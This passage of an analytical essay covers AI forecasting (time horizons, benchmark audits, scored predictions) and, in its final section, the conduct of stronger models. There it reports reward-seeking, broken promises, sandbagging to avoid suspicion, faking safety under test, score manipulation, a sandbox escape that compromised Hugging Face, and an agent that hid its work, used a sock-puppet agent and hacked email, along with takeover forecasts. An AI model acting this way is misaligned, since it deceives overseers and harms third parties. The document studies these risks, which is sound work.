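The choice of theory matters most for work that needs high reliability. For Mythos Preview, the 99% horizon would be 15 minutes assuming a constant failure rate, but about three and a half minutes if METR's logistic curve is extended to 99%. METR publishes neither figure because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

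### How well the horizon is known

The suite behind those values has 228 tasks, only five of which take people 16 hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The highest values are therefore very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to about 60 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned in March that the suite was nearly saturated.

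The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and they rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but a bias that grows with task length would. METR might have such a bias if it gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

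A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but it rises steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who extends the trend line assumes that the next tenfold gain will resemble the last, which was not true of these two.

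GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks by exploiting flaws in them, so its estimated 50% time horizon depends on how those runs are counted. Metavert gives the horizon as about 11 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not endorse any of these estimates.

### From timed tasks to real jobs

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of paid work.

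Companies have begun to publish time horizons for their own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this difference may come from converting an index into hours, and some from comparing a contractor's time on an isolated task with an employee's time on a familiar project.

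A gap of this size is compatible with rapid progress if it stays constant. Thirty-three times is about five doublings, so at METR's pace since 2023 of one doubling every 129 days, real work would trail the benchmark by about 21 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but a widening gap would be a more serious problem for forecasters than a large but constant one, because no fixed correction could remove it.

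### An audit of the forecasting evidence

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the data. By August 12, 2026, his sample contained 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, so only those seven can be used to relate computation directly to task length. The gaps differ systematically between open-weight and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems had a computation estimate and none had a time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, had no computation estimate.

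Changes to the tests can also distort benchmark trends. METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, and seven systems have time horizons measured on both versions. For these systems, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 2.6. Joining the two series would therefore show an acceleration that came from the change in tests, not from the models. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 systems tested on both versions to detect a 10% departure from a simple shift between the two scales.

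METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Those 52 results share tasks, procedures and curve-fitting choices, so an error in any of these would affect them all. The audit covers only a sample of results, and a different sample would give a different percentage, but any sample would show that there is no second long-running programme to check METR against.

In RAND's review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Evaluators then write new ones that target what models still do badly or what developers are working on. Because models' abilities are uneven, that choice changes the measured trend. If evaluators add mathematics and coding tests just as developers concentrate on those skills, an index will rise faster even if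 no other ability improves, while adding tests of clocks and crowded pictures will slow it down. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect indicators at once, including time horizons, private benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They also note that few forecasts of advanced AI have reached their target dates, so there is little data for calibrating the methods.

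## Dated predictions by sceptics and optimists

Trend lines are little help in predicting abilities that no model has shown yet, so forecasts of those abilities usually depend on the forecaster's view of what models understand. Several people made dated predictions based on such views between 2021 and 2025, and we can now check many of them against events up to December 2026.

### Two forecasts of a plateau

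Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) that no known way of improving language models would lead to AI as general as human intelligence. In Ruthenis's view, a model can solve only problems whose solutions were in its training data, and problems close to those. Ruthenis thought models look more general than they are because nobody knows how much the training data contain, and because users pick out the sensible ideas in a model's output, which the model itself can't do any better than chance. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable in particular settings, but expected them to fail outside those settings.

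Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, and said the rest of the forecast might not hold if it did. Much of mathematics remains unsolved, but within 20 months models had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, neither of which had a published solution to imitate. Ruthenis also expected reports of AI models making discoveries by themselves to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. In one early example, scientists had given a model a problem they already knew had an easy solution within reach, and Ruthenis counted choosing that problem as about 90% of the work. This objection does not apply to the Unique Games Conjecture, because nobody could have known beforehand that it had an easy solution within reach.

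The forecast was also wrong about long tasks. Ruthenis thought models were still no better than GPT-3.5 at staying on course, yet GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. The point about recognising good ideas has held up better, since models still struggled to pick out the key findings in Epoch AI's research tasks. Ruthenis's main prediction, that human-level AI will probably not arrive before 2030, is still unresolved.

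In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) distinguished shallow thinking from deep thinking. Shallow thinking covers recall and step-by-step work, including arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a useful new connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough. Lunt argued that the design of language models makes them bad at deep thinking. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers, so it can take only about 96 steps before it has to produce a token. If you start with 27 and repeatedly halve the number when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you reach 1 after 111 steps, which is too many for GPT-3 to work through before producing a token.

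A reasoning model can write the steps out, but Lunt objected that the model loses its working memory after every token. This is not quite right, because in the standard design each new token can use the activations from earlier ones. But the network can't feed the results of its later layers back into its earlier layers, except through the words it writes.

Lunt's predictions run to the end of 2027, but the prediction that AI would not generate important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident" has already failed. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a code that a specialist did not recognise, and the attack on HAWK exploited a weakness that experts had missed for two years. A defender could reply that both must have needed only shallow thinking, since a computer or other experts could check the results. But if every success counts as shallow once a model has achieved it, the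 distinction between shallow and deep thinking can no longer be used to predict anything.

Lunt also predicted that by the end of 2027, AI would beat a wide variety of video games it had not played before, and this is coming true early. GPT-6 Astra has nearly mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimates that Claude Fable took about as long to beat one video game as a typical ten-year-old would. Lunt thought such gains would come mostly from better memory, reasoning and agency rather than greater general intelligence. The ARC-AGI-3 result partly fits this, because Astra did much better when the software preserved its reasoning between moves.

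In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but has a less successful career than a classmate who did well after 100. He expected current methods to keep improving and to earn a great deal of money, but not to produce a system that learns as people do. He thought such a system would take new research, not just more computing power, and was 5 to 20 years away. The AI proofs of 2026 don't refute his view, because a model could prove theorems after an enormous amount of training and still learn an unfamiliar job more slowly than a person.

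### Slow change without a plateau

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also forecast slow change, but they base this on delays in putting AI to use rather than on a limit to what models can learn. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still normal in their sense. New methods have to become useful products, then people have to adopt those products, and then organisations have to change how they work. Each stage adds delays, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to unfold over decades.

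In conference slides with the same title, Narayanan added that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably, and passing the bar exam is a poor measure of legal work. Results since then have supported this claim. The best agents completed only about 62% of the everyday tasks in ShellBench, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any of its tasks.

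It is too early to score a prediction about decades, and the evidence so far is mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, but the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The proofs of 2026 don't count for much either way, because the forecast concerns how fast work changes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* made a similar point in September 2025, after many readers disappointed by GPT-5 had become interested in the original essay. It said that a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

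### Two scenarios of rapid progress

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It forecasts each year in turn, and he worked out each step by asking what developers could do next with the technology they had. Once a program predicts text well, developers can train it to write text, then to write notes to itself before answering, then to search the web. After that, they can have several copies divide up a task and review one another's work, an arrangement he called a "bureaucracy". He could reason this way without deciding whether the models really understood anything. He also predicted that people would still be arguing about how shallow the models' understanding was.

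Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed an AI 2027 author's earlier predictions with him. He had correctly predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer before they answered, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but he now puts the number in the billions.

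His errors were of other kinds. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. He told Collier that processing video games is expensive and that an AI that plays them would bring in little extra revenue. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet, with liberals and conservatives using separate technology by 2026, but this did not happen.

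Kokotajlo's record is impressive, but it is a selected case. People still discuss this forecast because it turned out well, and they have forgotten many others from 2021. He says he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. The leading company concentrates on models that speed up its own research, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. If this is right, today's gaps in ability matter little in the long run, because automated researchers will close them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo's median date for this "intelligence explosion" had moved to 2028 by publication. Events could therefore run somewhat behind the scenario and still match his expectations.

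AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities predicted in the AI 2027 scenario were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also correctly described the agents of 2025 as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

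By August 2026, progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The scenario was less accurate about mid-2026, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as it predicted. For the end of 2026, it predicted that the leading company's revenue would reach $55 billion a year. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. But the scenario's pace also implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, far above the roughly seven hours estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

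### How soon could AI replace programmers?

The scenario's authors now base much of their forecast on how much AI speeds up programming. They want to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. If programmers currently work u times as fast with AI as without it, and the gain u − 1 doubles every five months, the time until they work 20 times as fast is

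months = 5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates that the speedup, u, is 2, which gives 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028. Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. METR measured a speedup between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A speedup of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029. METR's range also fits a prediction by Lunt, who expected to gain less than 25% in productivity as a programmer through 2027.

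The formula also assumes that the gain will keep doubling until AI can do the whole job. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes one author's suggestion that progress may slow if models' technical skill improves faster than their judgement and trustworthiness. This is a serious possibility, since many of the failures in the Epoch AI and ShellBench results were failures of judgement.

### Judging how hard a task is

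Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do to some extent but fails for tasks it can't do at all. For example, in an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to take over tasks for which programmers could write down the rules. Neural networks soon made writing down the rules unnecessary. Economists then began to describe AI as a cheap way to make predictions, just before it started writing essays and computer code.

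Erdil proposes estimating how hard a task is from what the human brain needs to do it. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a 30-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds, so learning to think like an adult takes at most about 10^24 operations. Leading models already train with more than that, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations. Developers had used perhaps 10^30 by early 2025, and Erdil expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 30 and 45, the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is

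3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halved this to allow for errors in the model, which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. The estimate depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10^36 operations were certain to be enough, the same formula would give 50% before halving. Erdil thinks the true probability is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

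Erdil predicted that AI would catch up with people in scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because evolution had far longer to refine those two. This prediction has done well. By November 2026, models had proved famous conjectures but still miscounted mugs in pictures. However, the theory that models learn best where a computer can check the answer also predicts strong mathematics, so this success is not decisive evidence for Erdil's method.

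### Will abilities stay uneven?

In October 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued that AI may keep improving and still be bad at important things. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives four reasons:

- Some results are much easier to check than others. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but a business strategy may take years to judge.
- Some jobs depend on information that is hard to put into a prompt. A colleague of hers who manages grants has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception.
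- In some settings, other people are trying to make the AI fail, as hackers and military opponents do.
- Some work is physical, including much laboratory research.

Only the first reason concerns how models learn. The others would make AI's usefulness uneven even if models understood every concept perfectly.

Toner thinks policymakers should pay attention to the order in which abilities arrive, because it affects who gains power and who can respond. It might make sense to wait for better models before using AI for safety research or for defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons if progress were even, but if it is uneven, those uses may lag behind the dangerous ones unless people work on them now. People and AI may also work together for longer than many expect, so it is worth studying how they do it.

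The main objection to Toner's argument is that an AI able to do AI research could remove its own weaknesses. So far, models have not done well at inventing new training methods. But weaknesses can also disappear quickly without models inventing new methods, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Toner's argument allows for this, because she does not claim that any particular weakness is permanent.

Whether unevenness lasts also affects the dates that experts give. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel from April 20 to May 11, 2026 for *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). It asked panelists when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records.

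The word "every" explains part of the gap between these dates and the ones in *AI 2027*. If AI passed the bar in 95% of those occupations by 2030 but took until 2050 to pass it in the rest, 2050 would be the correct answer, although most of the change would have come 20 years earlier. The panel also answered before the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

### What caused the errors

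| Forecast | Prediction that failed | What happened | Likely cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | Reports of discoveries by AI will prove misleading | Models produced proofs that a computer has checked | View of understanding |
| Lunt | No important breakthroughs except by accident | The same proofs, and the attack on HAWK | View of understanding |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Training on games will produce agents | Developers used mathematics, code and web research | Training methods |
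| Kokotajlo, 2021 | The chip shortage will ease in 2024 | It got worse | Investment and construction |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI propaganda will divide the internet | It did not | Adoption |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Speed of technical progress |
| *AI 2027* | China will merge its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August | Government decisions |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Computers will do what programmers can specify | Neural networks learned without written rules | Training methods |

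Some of these causes are open to dispute. Ruthenis considered reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check and still expected it not to solve mathematics, so a failure to foresee new training methods may not explain the error. Kokotajlo is not sure he was wrong about propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

Forecasters can also underestimate adoption, although sceptics usually warn that they overestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose participants expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The best model scored 81%, but participants underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence made both mistakes in her own predictions for that year.

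## Predicting the conduct of stronger models

Most of these predictions concerned what AI would be able to do. Predicting what a model will do with its abilities is a separate problem, because a model can become more skilful without becoming more likely to do what its developers want. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin.

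### Good conduct as evidence

A test of conduct has the same weakness as a test of ability. A model may behave well because it does what its developers intend, or because it does whatever it expects the grader (the process that scores its outputs) to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that both behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, a tester needs a case where the grader rewards something the developers don't intend, the equivalent of the photograph of a cow on a beach.

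The difference doesn't show up in ordinary scores either. In the four controlled environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate how likely their answers were to be correct, and to manipulate a score field they could access. In some cases, the normal performance score stayed the same or improved while these hidden shortcuts became more common.

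### Narrow abilities can do damage

A model may do harm even if it understands little. One that miscounts mugs may still be able to break into a computer network, and the break-in does the same damage whatever the model understands. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. An agent operated by OpenAI left what was supposed to be an isolated test of hacking ability, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to see what the models could do.

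Brinsa stresses that the models broke in without having developed a political agenda. Skill at the task and a weak barrier were enough. Such an agent would be more dangerous if it had a poor understanding of why people object to break-ins, because it would have one less reason to stop.

### The hot mess argument

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, a very capable system pursues a slightly wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and overthrows governments in the process. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noticed that the story assumes a more intelligent system will also be more coherent, meaning that all its actions will serve one goal. People are the most intelligent animals, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He proposed that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". If so, their failures would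 resemble industrial accidents, and developers would anticipate them because the incoherence would be obvious at every stage.

As a first test, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some listed 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions, five ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a clever animal's actions may look incoherent only because people don't understand them.

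He also saw that a less coherent system can still be more effective:

effective capability ≈ total capability × share applied coherently

If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 50% to 20%, effective capability rises from 5 to 20. A system can therefore become less coherent without becoming safer.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

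error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose three shopping agents have instructions to spend exactly $50, and each of them spends one of two amounts with equal probability:

| Agent | Amount spent | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
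| Consistent overspender | $58 or $62 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 4% |
| Erratic spender | $40 or $60 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Nearly exact spender | $49 or $51 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The overspender and the erratic spender have almost the same error, but the overspender behaves as if its target were about $60. Averaging over many choices would bring only the erratic spender's total close to $50.

The main tests ran Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on software problems and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. In every setting, incoherence or a related measure of variation rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the study also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short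 ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but no more consistent, or even less so, on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. The results of Humanity's First Exam fit the trend on easy questions, since GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were far more consistent than those of the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

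Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a function's lowest point. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, but an agent can't average away an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file. From these results, the researchers predict that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, it will more often cause accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal.

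*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the incoherence score measures a share of the error, not its size. The nearly exact spender in the table is 100% incoherent, yet it does its job better than the other two. An AI that pursued a harmful goal just as precisely would be no safer for having a high incoherence score. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer, meanwhile, would count as perfectly coherent. The critique adds that the study's assumptions nearly rule out models that deceive their testers.

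Varied methods can also look like varied goals under this measure. A burglar who tries a different window each night has a consistent aim, but someone who recorded only the windows would call him erratic. Hägele and colleagues measured models' answers and the software tests their code passed, which show how a model misses a known target but not whether it has another target of its own.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Bias can arise because a model fails to learn what its training rewards, or because the training rewards the wrong thing. Greater capability should reduce the failure to learn but won't correct a faulty reward. They believe the rewards in their tasks were sound, but they worry that bias would dominate where rewards are faulty.

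### Following the grader

The opposing view is that training teaches models to pursue reward consistently. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model reward-hacks when it earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as a game-playing program did when it spun a boat in circles to collect points. A model is reward-seeking when it works out what will earn a high score and acts accordingly, which the boat program could not do because it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may also behave perfectly, without any reward hacking, if it decides against cheating because a grader would probably catch it.

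Højmark and colleagues, a team from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI that includes Meinke, found a way to measure reward-seeking. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership, or the user, prefers the opposite. The other copy read documents with the preferences swapped. Simply telling the model in a prompt would have been less reliable, because it might not have believed the claim. The measure, as their article *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) defines it, is

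grader gap = (rate of behaviour f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

In both cases, the other authority disagrees with the grader. A model that ignores the grader should not have a large positive gap.

The researchers started with harmless coding style choices, such as choosing between two equivalent ways to write a loop. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late versions of o3. The gap changed comparatively little when two other authorities conflicted in the documents, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

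The most striking result concerns honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

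Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke the promise about as often as the 87% copy. So it usually behaved as it would for a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means.

The measure also worked on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. The trained model's gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second reward-hacking model changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less fully.

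But o3 dates from 2025, and these versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the models people use now. The result may not hold for other developers' models either. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear when the method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This is evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable problems doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one course project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

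When a model suspects it is being tested, its conduct in the test is a weaker guide to what it will do later. For example, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

### Stating a rule and following it

The broken promises also show that a model's statement of a rule is weak evidence of how it will act. Some gaps between words and actions, as in potemkins, are failures to apply a concept. The late version of o3 instead changed its conduct according to the reward it expected. It had made the promise itself, and its written reasoning often acknowledged the conflict. It was also able to keep the promise, since the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty kept it 91% of the time.

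In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again, what the grader supposedly rewarded affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's.

Højmark and colleagues also cite an incident from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It could hardly have reasoned this way without knowing that a checker would object, so it would probably have answered questions about the rules correctly.

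Explaining a rule more clearly may help a model that misunderstands it, but not one that understands it and expects a reward for breaking it. Punishing the violation in training may not help either, because the model may learn only that this particular grader penalises it.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

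As a simplified example, suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts, divided evenly among kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000 kinds. The habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn rewards in all 10,000 attempts either way, so its advantage over any single trick grows with the number of kinds of task.

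*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare when training starts, enough variety can make it dominant by the end. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, which means that

variety needed ≈ c × p^(−k)

where p is the initial probability of reward-seeking and c and k are positive constants. If k were 1, for instance, a tendency ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety.

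The same reasoning may favour plain reward-seeking over a hidden long-term plan. A model with such a plan has to reason that pleasing the grader for now serves its real goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training never uses the part of this reasoning that determines when the model should stop pleasing the grader, so that part may gradually disappear.

A model can score well across environments by seeking reward or, if the graders reward it, by doing what the developers intend. Reward-seeking scores higher only where a grader rewards something else, so its advantage depends on how many graders are faulty. Better graders would reduce that advantage, but they would not remove reward-seeking that a model had already learned, because it would then score the same as doing what the developers intend.

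### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's preferences, has made the most alarming forecast that this view supports. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after he joined OpenAI's board, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

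*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the worry that training gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing website. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent to pose as a user who supported the change, and broke into the maintainer's email.

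These actions all served one aim over many steps, which is hard to reconcile with the view of AI as a hot mess. But a single run can't show whether the agent would do the same every time, and testers would have to repeat it to separate bias from variance. Breaking a promise to finish a coding task is also very different from seizing power. A reward-seeking model might have a reason to take control of its own grading, but Højmark and colleagues' experiments didn't test whether one would.

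Christiano's forecast combines a claim about ability with one about conduct. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that would slow them down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, then at full speed

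P(takeover | superintelligence) > 0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 30%

Someone who expects incoherent failures would dispute this 30% figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would presumably dispute the one-in-three figure, since it gave much later dates for a milestone that seems less demanding than superintelligence.

### What each explanation of competence predicts

The explanations of uneven ability also suggest different kinds of misconduct:

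| Explanation | Expected misconduct | What repeated tests would find |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow competence | Erratic accidents in unfamiliar situations | Good conduct in familiar cases and varied failures elsewhere |
| Sound ability used unreliably | Rare lapses anywhere | Occasional failures scattered over all cases |
| Patchwork | Skilled pursuit of a wrong goal in some settings | The same failure almost every time in those settings |

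Rare lapses can still do a lot of harm. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks will do so about 100 times a day if people give it a million tasks a day. Testers would need very large samples to find such lapses, but independent checks on each action could catch many of them.

A patchwork of abilities is more worrying when a model is robustly good at carrying out plans but has only a shallow understanding of what people want. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the setting. A model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a task resembles its training. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, likewise proposes describing models in terms of computations that particular contexts activate. If this is right, months of good behaviour in chat are weak evidence of how the same model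 will behave as an agent.

We cannot infer what a model's goal will be from any of the three explanations. A robustly competent model could pursue a wrong goal in every setting, and its skill would make it harder to stop. Forecasting a model's conduct therefore requires evidence about what its training rewarded as well as about its ability.

The o3 experiment suggests a way to get some of that evidence. A merely careless model would have broken its promise about equally often whichever preference the documents attributed to the grader. The late version's rates differed by 78 percentage points, so carelessness can't explain most of its broken promises.
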